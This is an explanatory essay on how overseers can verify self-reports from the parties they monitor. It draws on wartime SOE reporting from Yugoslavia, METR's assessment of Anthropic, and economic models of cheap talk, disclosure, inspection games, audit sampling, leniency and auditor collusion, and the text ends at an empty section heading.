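# How overseers can check reports supplied by the party they oversee

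## The problem of depending on the monitored party for information

An overseer is a person or body that must judge how another party behaves and act on that judgement. Examples include a ministry deciding whether to keep arming a foreign resistance movement, a regulator deciding whether a factory may keep running, and an outside assessor telling the public whether an AI company's precautions are adequate. Each has to find out what the monitored party (the faction, firm, state or developer under judgement) is really doing, and very often the easiest or only way is to ask it. The answer is a self-report, which is information the monitored party supplies about its own conduct. The monitored party usually stands to gain or lose something depending on the answer, such as weapons, a licence or permission to sell a product.

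Britain had this problem in occupied Yugoslavia during the Second World War. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation that supported resistance movements, had an officer, Captain Bill Hudson, with the royalist leader Draža Mihailović. According to *Mihailovic or Tito?* (Cripps, 2001), Hudson for a time had only limited use of Mihailović's radio. After a radio operator joined him in September 1942, he could report more freely, but only from Mihailović's headquarters and about Mihailović's men. SOE and the Foreign Office received virtually no other information. A more senior officer, Colonel Bill Bailey, arrived that Christmas, but in March 1943 Mihailović left the headquarters without telling him where he was going or why. Even if Hudson and Bailey were entirely truthful, their reports could show London the war only from Mihailović's camp. When an observer sees only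 what his host lets him see, his reports are close to the host's self-reports.

Outside assessors of AI companies also work from what those companies agree to show them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent about eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR used internal data provided by Anthropic and interviews with employees. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) said the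 public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. METR also has to trust that Anthropic gave it the information that mattered.

In the AI cases, a frontier developer is a company that trains, or substantially extends, general-purpose AI models near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of such companies, counts a model as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, and two checkpoints of one model can behave differently. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company, for instance to write its code, whether or not the public ever gets to use it. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack, or tends to misbehave, for example by deceiving its users. Developers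 usually summarise the results in a system card, a document they publish about a model and its risks.

### Why overseers end up dependent

Distance is the most obvious cause, and it explains most of Hudson's predicament. Secrecy matters more in the AI case, and some of it is legitimate. A developer that published every weakness in its safeguards would help people get round them, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety-relevant details should stay confidential. Even generous access has limits. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have, but withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

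Most governments also struggle to hire and keep people who understand frontier models well enough to question a developer's account of them, and access alone does not solve this. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it. An overseer with less knowledge than METR would probably have had to trust someone else's interpretation.

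Checking takes time and money from both sides. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. The lightest takes a few weeks to a few months and relies partly on the company's written statements. The heaviest would continuously verify the company's conduct and try to detect active deception, but they do not think anyone can do this yet.

Together, these causes create a trade-off between independence and access. METR's web page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on its evaluations of AI models and marks twelve of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three, which had no company involvement, all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that had published their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that anyone could run them. When a developer keeps the weights private, an assessor who wants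 more access than an ordinary customer has must ask the developer for it. Running its own tests does not entirely remove the assessor's dependence on the developer. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it also gave the company an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

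### The honest party's difficulty

When readers cannot check developers' reports, careful developers are also at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers publish the same claim, that their safeguards stop nearly all attempts at misuse. One spent a year testing whether it was true, and the other did not check. A reader who cannot verify the claim has to give both developers' statements the same weight, so the year of testing does not make the careful developer more credible. Brundage and colleagues describe the result as adverse selection: responsible developers bear higher costs, less cautious ones make similar claims more cheaply, and the market has no way to reward the difference.

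Sometimes an honest party could prove its case only by disclosing information it has good reason to keep secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's assessment on these grounds. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that showing exactly what drove the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. That may well be right, but a company with something to hide could offer the same explanation, and an outsider who sees only the redacted text cannot tell it from an honest one.

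### Three faults in a self-report

A self-report may contain false statements, whether through honest error or deliberate fraud. Fraud is harder for a checker to detect because the person committing it arranges the evidence to agree with the lie, while an honest mistake leaves the contrary evidence in place. Brundage and colleagues expect their two lighter levels of audit to catch some errors but think they are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

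A self-report may also leave things out. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recorded that by May 2025 OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 with no system card, and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing anything about its safety testing. Companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public releases, though some people argued that the promise set no deadline. Outsiders noticed these gaps easily because both models were available to the public. When only a developer's own staff use a model, there is no public release to prompt outsiders to look for a system card.

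A report can mislead even when every statement in it is true, because the reporter chooses which truths to include. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how slight the difference can be between this and ordinary summarising. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

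The public sentence was true on Anthropic's own best estimate, and nothing in the episode shows that Anthropic intended to mislead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, though it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But a reader who took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean something like 1.4 could not find out how close the estimate was. Overseers can rarely establish why a reporter chose one true sentence over another, but they can ask for the number and its range.

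### Correctness and completeness

Overseers need to test a self-report separately for correctness and completeness. Correctness is whether what the monitored party reported is true, and completeness is whether it reported everything it should have.

A factory with ten chimneys might submit an emissions log that lists only eight. An inspector measures all eight and finds every figure in the log accurate. The log is correct, because its statements about the listed chimneys are true, but it is incomplete, because it omits two chimneys that should be on it. Measuring the listed chimneys again would not reveal the omission, since an inspector who chooses what to check from a list can never choose an item that is missing from it.

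Suppose a firm lists forty items, two of the entries are false, and checking a false entry always exposes it. If the inspector checks ten entries at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − (30/40 × 29/39), or about 44 per cent. With twenty checks it is about 76 per cent, and with forty it is 100 per cent. Now suppose that all forty entries are true but the firm has kept two other items off the list. Checking the listed entries has no chance of revealing either missing item, even if the inspector checks all forty.

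To test completeness, the overseer needs a second list from an independent channel, meaning a source of information that the monitored party neither produces nor controls. An aerial photograph would do for the chimneys. For a frontier developer, the missing items might be other checkpoints, research models, versions tuned for a single customer, or internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can show one flagship system to be well controlled and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. The finding would be true but would mislead anyone who took it as a verdict on the whole company. They suggest looking at computing hardware, since an unannounced training run or internal deployment would still use some, and a gap in the company's computing records could point to it. But if the company also keeps the hardware records, the second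 list is another self-report, and the comparison tests only whether the two agree.

Whether a report is complete also depends on what the monitored party is required to tell its overseer. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" was incomplete if the company had a duty to publish its estimate and the uncertainty around it, but sufficient if it only had to say something true on the subject. Many apparent disputes over candour are really about what the rule requires, and an overseer who has never written the rule down is in a weak position to complain.

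An assessor's own publication can have the same gap. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR had allowed participants to leave the exercise silently before they approved any non-public material for it. Readers can partly check what METR wrote about those four companies, but they cannot tell from the list whether a fifth started and dropped out. METR disclosed the arrangement, so readers at least know that this could have happened.

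### Four families of remedy

An overseer can gather information independently of the party it oversees. British codebreakers did this for Yugoslavia, and learned from intercepted signals that Mihailović was directing a battle against the rival communist Partisans at a time when Bailey did not know where he was.

An overseer can closely check a small sample of entries that the reporter can't predict. This tests the entries the reporter has listed, but it can cover items the reporter left out only if the overseer can draw the sample from some other list.

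An overseer can try to make a false report do the reporter more harm than good by fining those who lie, withdrawing their aid or licence, and treating those who own up more leniently.

An overseer can also change who appoints the checker, who pays it and who gives it information, which are separate matters. METR, for example, takes no payment for its assessments, but Anthropic invited it in and supplied the data. CNA reported that experts were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

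### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal theory can show which arrangements fail under stated assumptions about what reporters and overseers want, but it cannot estimate how large the effects are in a real ministry or firm. Wartime archives let historians compare what an overseer believed with what the monitored party was doing at the time, which contemporaries could rarely do, but the cases are few and cannot be rerun with a different policy. Field experiments that assign a checking rule at random give the best measure of whether the rule changed what people reported, although a result from one country's factories may not hold elsewhere. Official inquiries can often compel documents and testimony, and so reveal what went wrong inside the checking body. Governments tend to open them after a disaster, however, so they are a poor guide to how often similar arrangements worked.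 The record of AI oversight up to late 2026 is the most direct evidence about AI companies, but it is also the thinnest, because it is short, largely voluntary, and in good part produced by the companies themselves or by assessors who need their cooperation. Inspection regimes built on declarations, such as nuclear safeguards, show how far physical measurement can test what a state has declared, and how much harder it is to find what the state left out.

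## Theory: what an unchecked report can convey

Since the early 1980s, economists have built mathematical models in which one party knows something, an overseer has to act on it, and the two want different outcomes. The simplest models, in which the overseer never checks the report, show how much the overseer can learn from a self-report alone, and so how much a check would have to add.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

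Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make freely and the listener cannot verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, the speaker in effect reports honestly but coarsely, revealing only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a factory knows how well its filters work on a scale from 0 to 1. The inspector cannot test them and thinks every value equally likely. Call the true value θ and the inspector's rating a. The inspector's loss is (a − θ)², so she wants the rating to match the truth. The factory's loss is (a − θ − b)², so it wants a rating higher than the truth by its bias, b. Let b be 0.05.

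Exact reports don't work, even with a bias this small. If the inspector believed exact figures, a factory at 0.60 would claim 0.65. She could subtract 0.05 from every claim, but the factory would then claim 0.70. The factory can allow for any correction she adopts.

Coarse reports can work, because a factory that wants to exaggerate then has to exaggerate by a lot. Say the factory can report only "poor" (from 0 to c₁), "fair" (from c₁ to c₂) or "good" (from c₂ to 1). An inspector who believes the report picks the midpoint of the range, which minimises her expected loss. For honesty to hold, a factory exactly at a cut has to be indifferent between the reports on either side of it. Otherwise factories close to the cut would do better by choosing the wrong one. A factory at c₁ wants a rating of c₁ + b, so that figure must lie halfway between the midpoints of "poor" and "fair":

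c₁ + b = ½ × [c₁/2 + (c₁ + c₂)/2]

This simplifies to c₂ = 2c₁ + 4b, so "fair" covers a range 4b wider than "poor". The same condition at c₂ makes "good" 4b wider than "fair". With b = 0.05, the three widths are c₁, c₁ + 0.2 and c₁ + 0.4, and they must add up to 1. So 3c₁ + 0.6 = 1, which puts the cuts at about 0.133 and 0.467.

The inspector's three ratings are then about 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. A factory at 0.10 would like a rating of 0.15. Reporting "fair" would get it 0.300, which is 0.150 too high, while honestly reporting "poor" gets it 0.067, which is only about 0.083 too low, so it reports "poor".

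A fourth report is impossible at this bias, because the widths would add up to at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the scale has length 1. In general, N different reports are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven reports, and a bias of 0.1 allows at most two. Once b reaches 0.25, even two are impossible and the inspector learns nothing, although the factory wants a rating only a quarter of the scale above the truth.

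The ranges also get wider in the direction the factory would like to exaggerate. A report of "poor" narrows the truth to about an eighth of the scale, while "good" covers more than half of it, so an overseer can learn more from an unfavorable report than from a favorable one.

With no report at all, the inspector's expected loss is 0.083. The three-report arrangement cuts it to about 0.016, so a mildly biased party can still tell her most of what she needs. The remaining vagueness hurts the factory too. Its expected loss is the inspector's plus b², or about 0.018. If it could bind itself to report exactly, it would lose only 0.0025. So before it knows how its filters will turn out, the factory would pay something for a credible check.

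These figures describe the best case. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides, also covers "babbling", in which the speaker's words are unrelated to the truth, so the listener ignores them. Babbling is always a possible outcome, and when the two parties' interests are exactly opposed, neither can do better than babbling. The calculation also assumes that the inspector knows b. A real overseer usually has to guess how far the monitored party would like to mislead her, and if she guesses too low, she will take "good" to mean something better than it does.

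### Evidence that a party can withhold but not forge

Many self-reports include evidence that the monitored party can withhold but not alter, such as a certified laboratory reading. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik places this case and cheap talk at opposite ends of a continuum, with reporters who can lie at some cost in between. Audit theory covers the penalties that create such costs, but unforgeable evidence changes the result even without penalties.

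Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who could conceal any of his data but not misreport it. He proved that the salesman would disclose everything relevant to the buyer's decision, and he credited essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman. He also had regulated firms in mind.

Imagine five factories with certified scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The inspector knows that each factory has a certificate, but not which factory has which score.

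- If all five stay silent, her best estimate for each is the average, 3. The factories with 4 and 5 do better by showing their certificates.
- She now knows that the silent factories have 1, 2 or 3, so her estimate for them falls to 2. The factory with 3 shows its certificate.
- The remaining two average 1.5, so the factory with 2 discloses as well.
- Only the factory with 1 is left, and the inspector can work out its score whether it speaks or not.

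Economists call this unravelling. The inspector only has to assume the worst about whatever a factory leaves out, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". She does not need the power to fine anyone or search the premises.

The argument depends on several conditions, and real oversight often fails to meet at least one. Disclosure must not harm the monitored party except through the effect of the news itself. Anthropic defended its redactions in METR's assessment by saying that publication would help competitors. If that is true, a reader cannot assume that each redacted passage hides the worst possible news. The monitored party must also expect to benefit when the overseer's opinion of it improves. A resistance movement that proves it has plenty of ammunition, for example, may receive less.

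CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how unravelling can also fail when the reporting party does not know what its audience would regard as good news. Reporting high profits, for example, might please a company's lenders but provoke a regulator that sets its prices. If the company cannot tell whose reaction will matter more, it may prefer to say nothing.

Overseers also have limited time. In a second version of his model, Milgrom supposed that the buyer could absorb only k of the salesman's N pieces of data, so the salesman reports the k most favourable. If a firm has run twenty tests and its regulator can study only three, the regulator will see the three best results. She can infer that the other seventeen are no better than the worst of those three, but only if she knows the firm ran twenty.

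### When nobody knows whether the evidence exists

Milgrom acknowledged that his main result relies on the buyer being able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that others study the case where the buyer cannot verify how much data the salesman has, which again raises the problem of completeness.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* traces one answer to his work and to later papers in the 1980s: some firms have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

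The effect can be large. Suppose a factory's true score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that with probability p it holds a certificate showing the score. Factories with certificates disclose any score above some threshold x and hide the rest. A factory exactly at the threshold must be indifferent, so x has to equal the inspector's estimate for a silent factory. That estimate averages the factories with no certificate, whose mean score is ½, and the factories hiding one, whose mean score is x/2:

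x = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × x × (x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × x]

The solution is x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). If three-quarters of factories have certificates, x is one-third. A quarter of all factories are silent because they have no certificate, and another quarter because they are hiding a low score. If 99 per cent have certificates, the threshold falls only to about 0.09, so the worst 9 per cent or so of certificate holders still stay silent.

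A fully rational inspector is right on average about silent factories, since she knows that some of them are hiding something. But she can't tell which, so she gives them all the same rating. That rating is too high for the worst factories and too low for those that honestly have no certificate. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case in which a seller's quality test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but stays silent about a bad one, so that buyers can't tell it from an inconclusive one.

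An overseer who knows which tests took place can restore some of the pressure to disclose, even without seeing any results, by treating a missing result as a bad one. She could learn which tests took place from a register that lists every test before it starts, provided that the monitored party could not run unregistered tests.

### How people read silence in the laboratory

Unravelling also requires overseers to be as suspicious of silence as the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments. A sender with private information could either disclose it truthfully or stay silent, and a receiver then had to act. Senders always had the information, so Dye's explanation could not account for any silence, and in theory nearly all of them should have disclosed.

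In fact, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Senders who said they expected receivers to interpret silence favourably withheld more, and senders' expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* attributes this to receivers partly ignoring the link between what a sender knew and whether the sender disclosed it.

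In the five-factory example, this kind of trust misleads the inspector. If she treats silence as a score of 2.5, the factories with scores of 1 and 2 both stay silent. Their true average is 1.5, so she overrates silent factories by one point on average. This is worse than the situation Dye described, because her estimate is now wrong on average as well as imprecise.

The experiment used a very simple game, and a professional regulator may be warier than a laboratory participant. The role of feedback is still concerning, because an overseer who never learns what a redacted passage or an unpublished test contained gets no feedback on her assumptions, and experience alone may not make her more suspicious.

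### What a second reporter adds

An overseer who cannot check a report may be able to ask a second person who knows the facts, but whether this helps depends mainly on what that person wants. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies a decision maker who consults two perfectly informed experts, each with a bias. When both experts are biased in the same direction, she never gains by consulting both, because the second has no reason to expose an exaggeration that suits him too.

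When the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. An expert who wants a higher rating must allow for another who would gain by correcting an inflated claim. Even so, Krishna and Morgan found that one report from each, given in turn, never reveals the whole truth. The published version, *A Model of Expertise* (2001), showed that the whole truth may come out in a longer debate that allows rebuttal. Krishna and Morgan also concluded that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value", so conflict between experts is useful only within limits.

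Those results concern a single quantity, such as one rating. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 2002) found that when the overseer needs to know several quantities, two reporters can generally reveal everything, however large their conflict of interest with her. Suppose a regulator must rate a railway's track and its trains. The track company cares only about getting a flattering rating for the track, and the train operator cares only about getting one for the trains. If each knows the condition of both, the regulator can ask the track company about the trains and the train operator about the track, since neither has a reason to lie about what the other is rated on.

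Reporters' interests are rarely so neatly separated, but the method still works in many mixed cases. For each reporter, the overseer looks for the combination of facts on which that reporter's interests match her own, and relies on the reporter only for that combination. The method fails if both reporters are reliable about the same combination. Suppose each company wanted its own rating raised and the other's lowered by the same amount, as resistance movements competing for the same supplies might. The overseer could then trust both companies about the sum of the two ratings, but would have no reliable source for the difference.

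Battaglini's result also assumes that the unknown quantities have no upper or lower limits, and Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) re-examined the question without that assumption. When there are limits, two reports may together imply something impossible, and the overseer's response to the contradiction can reward a lie. Some arrangements that produce truthful reports also fail once each reporter has even a small chance of making an honest mistake, because a disagreement no longer proves that someone lied.

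Two reporters who collude act like a single reporter. Suppose one wants a rating 0.4 above the truth and the other wants it 0.1 below, and they agree to compensate each other so as to minimise their combined loss, which is smallest at a rating 0.15 above the truth. The overseer then faces the equivalent of a single reporter with a bias of 0.15, who can send only two distinct messages. Reporters with equal and opposite biases would gain nothing by colluding over the rating itself, but they may well collude over something they both want, such as a larger total budget.

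A shared source has a similar effect even if the reporters have not coordinated. If two observers each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. But if both repeat what the same headquarters told them, both will be wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the second report adds no information. An overseer therefore has to ask where each reporter got his information as well as what he stands to gain.

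## Theory: how much checking makes honest reporting pay

An overseer who can check some reports doesn't have to rely only on what the reporter wants her to know. Checks are expensive, so economists have asked how few she can make and still leave the reporter better off telling the truth.

### Which reports to check

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a payment that depends on something only one side can see, such as a firm's profit. An audit reveals the truth without error, but it costs something. Without an audit, the payment has to be the same whatever the profit was, because otherwise the firm would always report the profit that carried the smallest payment. Under the best contract, the firm pays a fixed sum when it does well and is audited only when it reports a low profit. Townsend pointed out that a bond works in much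 the same way, because the firm either pays what it promised or defaults and outsiders examine its books.

Suppose a factory owes an emissions charge of 100 if its emissions were high and 40 if they were low. No factory has a reason to falsely report high emissions, so the inspector can accept those reports and check only the reports of low emissions.

The overseer need not check every claim. In a second version of his model, Townsend showed that checking a random share of low reports can be better than checking them all. If a check is certain, a would-be liar strictly prefers to tell the truth, so the overseer can check with slightly lower probability and save on audits without making lying worthwhile. In the factory example, an undetected false claim saves 60. If a factory caught lying ends up 240 worse off than if it had told the truth, lying stops paying once the inspector checks one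 claim in five, since 60/(60 + 240) = 0.2.

In later models of tax auditing, random audits are best in very general circumstances, and the overseer should also reward people she audits and finds truthful.

A heavier penalty lets the overseer check less often. If a factory caught lying lost 5,940 instead of 240, she would need to check only one claim in a hundred. But the penalty is limited by what the monitored party has to lose. In the *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025) model, for example, an overseer can take at most everything the audited person has.

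### The inspection game

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the subject to studies of arms control in the 1960s and describe later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

In the simplest version, a violator gains g if nobody catches it and loses F if somebody does. The inspector visits with probability p. Her detection probability, q, is the chance that a visit reveals a violation that exists. She therefore catches a violator with probability pq, and the violator can expect

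(1 − pq) × g − pq × F

A party that obeys the rules gets 0, so it does at least as well by obeying them as by breaking them when pq is at least g/(g + F). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty.

If g is 1 and F is 4, the same proportions as in the factory example, the threshold is 0.2. The table shows how often the inspector has to visit with this penalty and with a heavier one.

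| Detection probability of a visit (q) | Visits needed if F = 4 | Visits needed if F = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.15 | no frequency is enough | 67% |
| 0.05 | no frequency is enough | no frequency is enough |

A monitored party that cannot refuse inspections may still profit from a violation if it can restrict what the inspector sees, so that her visits are unlikely to reveal it. An overseer negotiating access may therefore gain more from seeing one extra room or database than from doubling the number of visits.

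The average quality of an inspection can also be misleading, because the violator chooses where to hide things. If the inspector may enter only nine of a factory's ten buildings, a sensible violator would hide everything in the tenth, where the probability of detection is zero rather than 90 per cent.

Repeated visits help if each one gives her a fresh chance of finding the same violation. If one visit has a 15 per cent chance of finding it, two independent visits have a chance of 1 − 0.85², or about 28 per cent, which is enough when F is 4. If both visits fail because of the same locked door, the chance stays at 15 per cent however often she comes back.

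False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less rewarding. Suppose the inspector wrongly accuses an honest factory 10 per cent of the time, and each accusation costs it 1. An honest factory expects to lose 0.1, so the chance of catching a violator has to rise from 0.2 to 0.22 to keep honesty worthwhile.

### Whether the overseer will really check

All these thresholds assume that the overseer makes the checks she has threatened. But if the threat works and everyone obeys, each check costs her money and finds nothing, so she would rather not check. Once the monitored parties realise this, the threat stops working.

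Avenhaus illustrates the problem with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If everyone paid, the operator would save money by not checking tickets, but if it never checked, passengers would stop paying. In the only stable outcome, the operator checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without paying equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.50 per check, the operator checks 5 per cent of passengers and 2.5 per cent travel without paying. So an overseer who can't commit to checking has to accept some cheating, and more of it when checks cost more.

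In this outcome, the fines should exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. In Munich, where inspectors checked at roughly the rate the model recommends, the fines covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual evaders recognised the inspectors before being checked, and that the inspectors took too little account of differences in when and how often people travelled. Evaders may therefore be able to predict checks that look random to the overseer.

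Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, describes two obstacles to committing to an audit policy. By the time an audit is due, the overseer may have learned enough from the other party's choices that a costly audit is no longer in her interest. And if the policy is random, outsiders can hardly tell whether she is following it, since an overseer who follows it might still check nobody in a given month by chance.

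One way round this is to delegate the checking. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, models a government that hands its tax audits to a manager with a simple incentive scheme based on publicly observable totals. In the model, the government does as well as if it could bind itself completely, and better than if it kept control of the audits and committed itself to the same totals. An overseer might also draw her sample in public, so that others can see whether she checked the items drawn.

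An overseer may have too few staff to check enough reports. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies someone who divides a good among n claimants but can audit only k of them. Each claimant wants as much as possible. Her best policy combines random audits aimed at particular claimants with changes to how much she gives out. An overseer who cannot check enough can therefore make lying less tempting by reducing what a successful lie would gain.

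### How many items to check

Inspectors often have to test a long list of declared items. Suppose the list has N items, d of them false, and that examining a false item always exposes it. If the inspector examines n items at random, each false item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping, and all d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. Let β be the chance of missing all of them that she is willing to accept. Then she needs

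n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

With 1,000 items, 20 of them false, and β at 0.05, this gives a sample of about 139 items. If only one item is false, she needs to check 950, so sampling saves her much less work when falsification is rare.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, gives this formula in a technical manual, IAEA (1982), and instructs inspectors always to round up, so they would sample 140 items. The formula slightly overstates the sample needed; an exact calculation for the same example gives 138. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that the exact method needs at most three fewer items than the approximation in all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards.

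The inspector does not know d, so the IAEA estimates it by dividing the total amount that would matter if it went missing by the amount in an average item. If losing 100 kilograms would be serious and each container holds 5, a cheat would have to empty 20 containers, so d is 20. Someone who stole less would have a better chance of escaping detection, but by assumption he would not have stolen enough to matter.

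A cheat gains nothing by spreading his false items over several lists, as long as the inspector applies the same rule to each. Suppose he puts 12 of the 20 in one warehouse and 8 in another. She misses all 12 with probability 0.05^(12/20), or about 0.17, and all 8 with probability 0.05^(8/20), or about 0.30. The chance that she misses all 20 is the product of the two, which is still 0.05.

If an examination exposes a false item only with probability q, she has to divide n by q. At q = 0.5 the sample doubles to about 278. At q = 0.1 even examining all 1,000 items is not enough, because she would still miss all 20 false ones about 12 per cent of the time.

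An overseer needs samples this large to be fairly sure that the list is sound. If she only wants to discourage lying, she can check far fewer items. Suppose 20 false entries together gain the firm 1, and the penalty for being caught is 4. A 20 per cent chance of detection is then enough, so β can be 0.8, and the formula gives a sample of only 12 items. But deterrence here depends entirely on the penalty. An overseer who finds nothing false in 12 items has learned little from the sample itself, and she has almost no protection if she is wrong about the firm's gain or its fear of punishment.

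A sample of any size will miss items that the firm has left off the list, and sampling can even encourage such omissions. A firm that expects the inspector to examine 140 entries has good reason to leave out its 20 awkward items instead of describing them falsely. If an overseer samples more thoroughly but still relies on the firm for the list, the same violations may disappear from it.

### Leniency for those who own up

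The monitored party knows what it has left out, and an overseer can try to make confessing worthwhile. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how much to reduce the penalty for those who confess. Someone who breaks a rule and stays silent faces a penalty s with probability p, so the expected penalty is p × s. If the authority sets the penalty for confessing at that amount, or slightly less, violators will confess.

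If the fine is £1 million and the authority examines one firm in five, always accurately, the charge for confessing should be £200,000. A firm deciding whether to break the rule would then expect to pay £200,000 for breaking it, whether or not it confessed, so the rule deters it as much as before.

The authority saves work because it need not examine firms that have confessed. If 30 out of 100 firms break the rule and confess, it examines a fifth of the remaining 70, which is 14, instead of a fifth of all 100, which is 20. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a fine five times as large.

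The discount for confessing has to be larger when examinations can miss a violation. If they miss half of violations, the expected fine is £100,000, and a firm will not confess if the charge for doing so is higher. A larger discount also deters fewer violations. The discount should shrink as evidence accumulates. Once investigators have an 80 per cent chance of proving the case, the charge for confessing should be £800,000.

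Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why many violators still keep quiet. Discounts are often too small. Some violators underestimate the chance or the size of the penalty, and others don't realise that they have broken a rule, like a firm that does not know one of its chemicals is regulated. Some also know that the authority is unlikely to catch them. A firm with a 5 per cent chance of detection expects to pay £50,000 if it keeps quiet, so it will not report itself and pay £200,000. Leniency therefore works worst on the violations that are hardest to detect, which are often the ones an overseer most needs to hear about.

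### When the checker has a price

So far we have assumed that the inspector reports whatever she finds. But many overseers rely on someone else to do the checking, and the monitored party may be able to bribe that person to stay silent.

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole modelled an overseer who relies on a supervisor for evidence about a third party. The supervisor can hide what he finds but cannot invent it, and the third party can pay him to hide it. To prevent this, the overseer has to make reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the largest bribe he could expect.

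In the inspection game with g at 1 and F at 4, a supervisor's report takes the violator from a gain of 1 to a loss of 4, so the supervisor's silence is worth up to 5 to the violator. If the overseer raises the penalty to 9 to inspect less often, silence becomes worth up to 10. Heavy fines reduce the number of inspections needed when the supervisor is honest, but they also raise the amount the overseer must pay to keep him honest. A lower penalty reduces the possible bribe but requires more inspections. With F at 1, silence is worth only 2, but the overseer has to catch half of all violators.

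A 1993 model by Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée adds a second checker. A firm's owners can use an internal auditor, who may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who will not. The external auditor does backchecks, which independently repeat checks the internal auditor has already made. The arithmetic of the inspection game then applies to the internal auditor. If he would take 5 to stay silent and would lose 20 in future work if exposed, backchecks that always find the truth must cover at least one in five of his audits to deter him, since 5/(5 + 20) = 0.2.

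An auditor whom the monitored party selects and pays may expect to lose the next contract if he reports bad news, which gives him much the same reason to keep quiet as a bribe would. Researchers have tested in field experiments whether changing auditors' pay changes their reports. The backcheck also has to be actually independent. If the second auditor depends on the same client, the firm may be able to silence both for only somewhat more money.

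### Patrols and complaints

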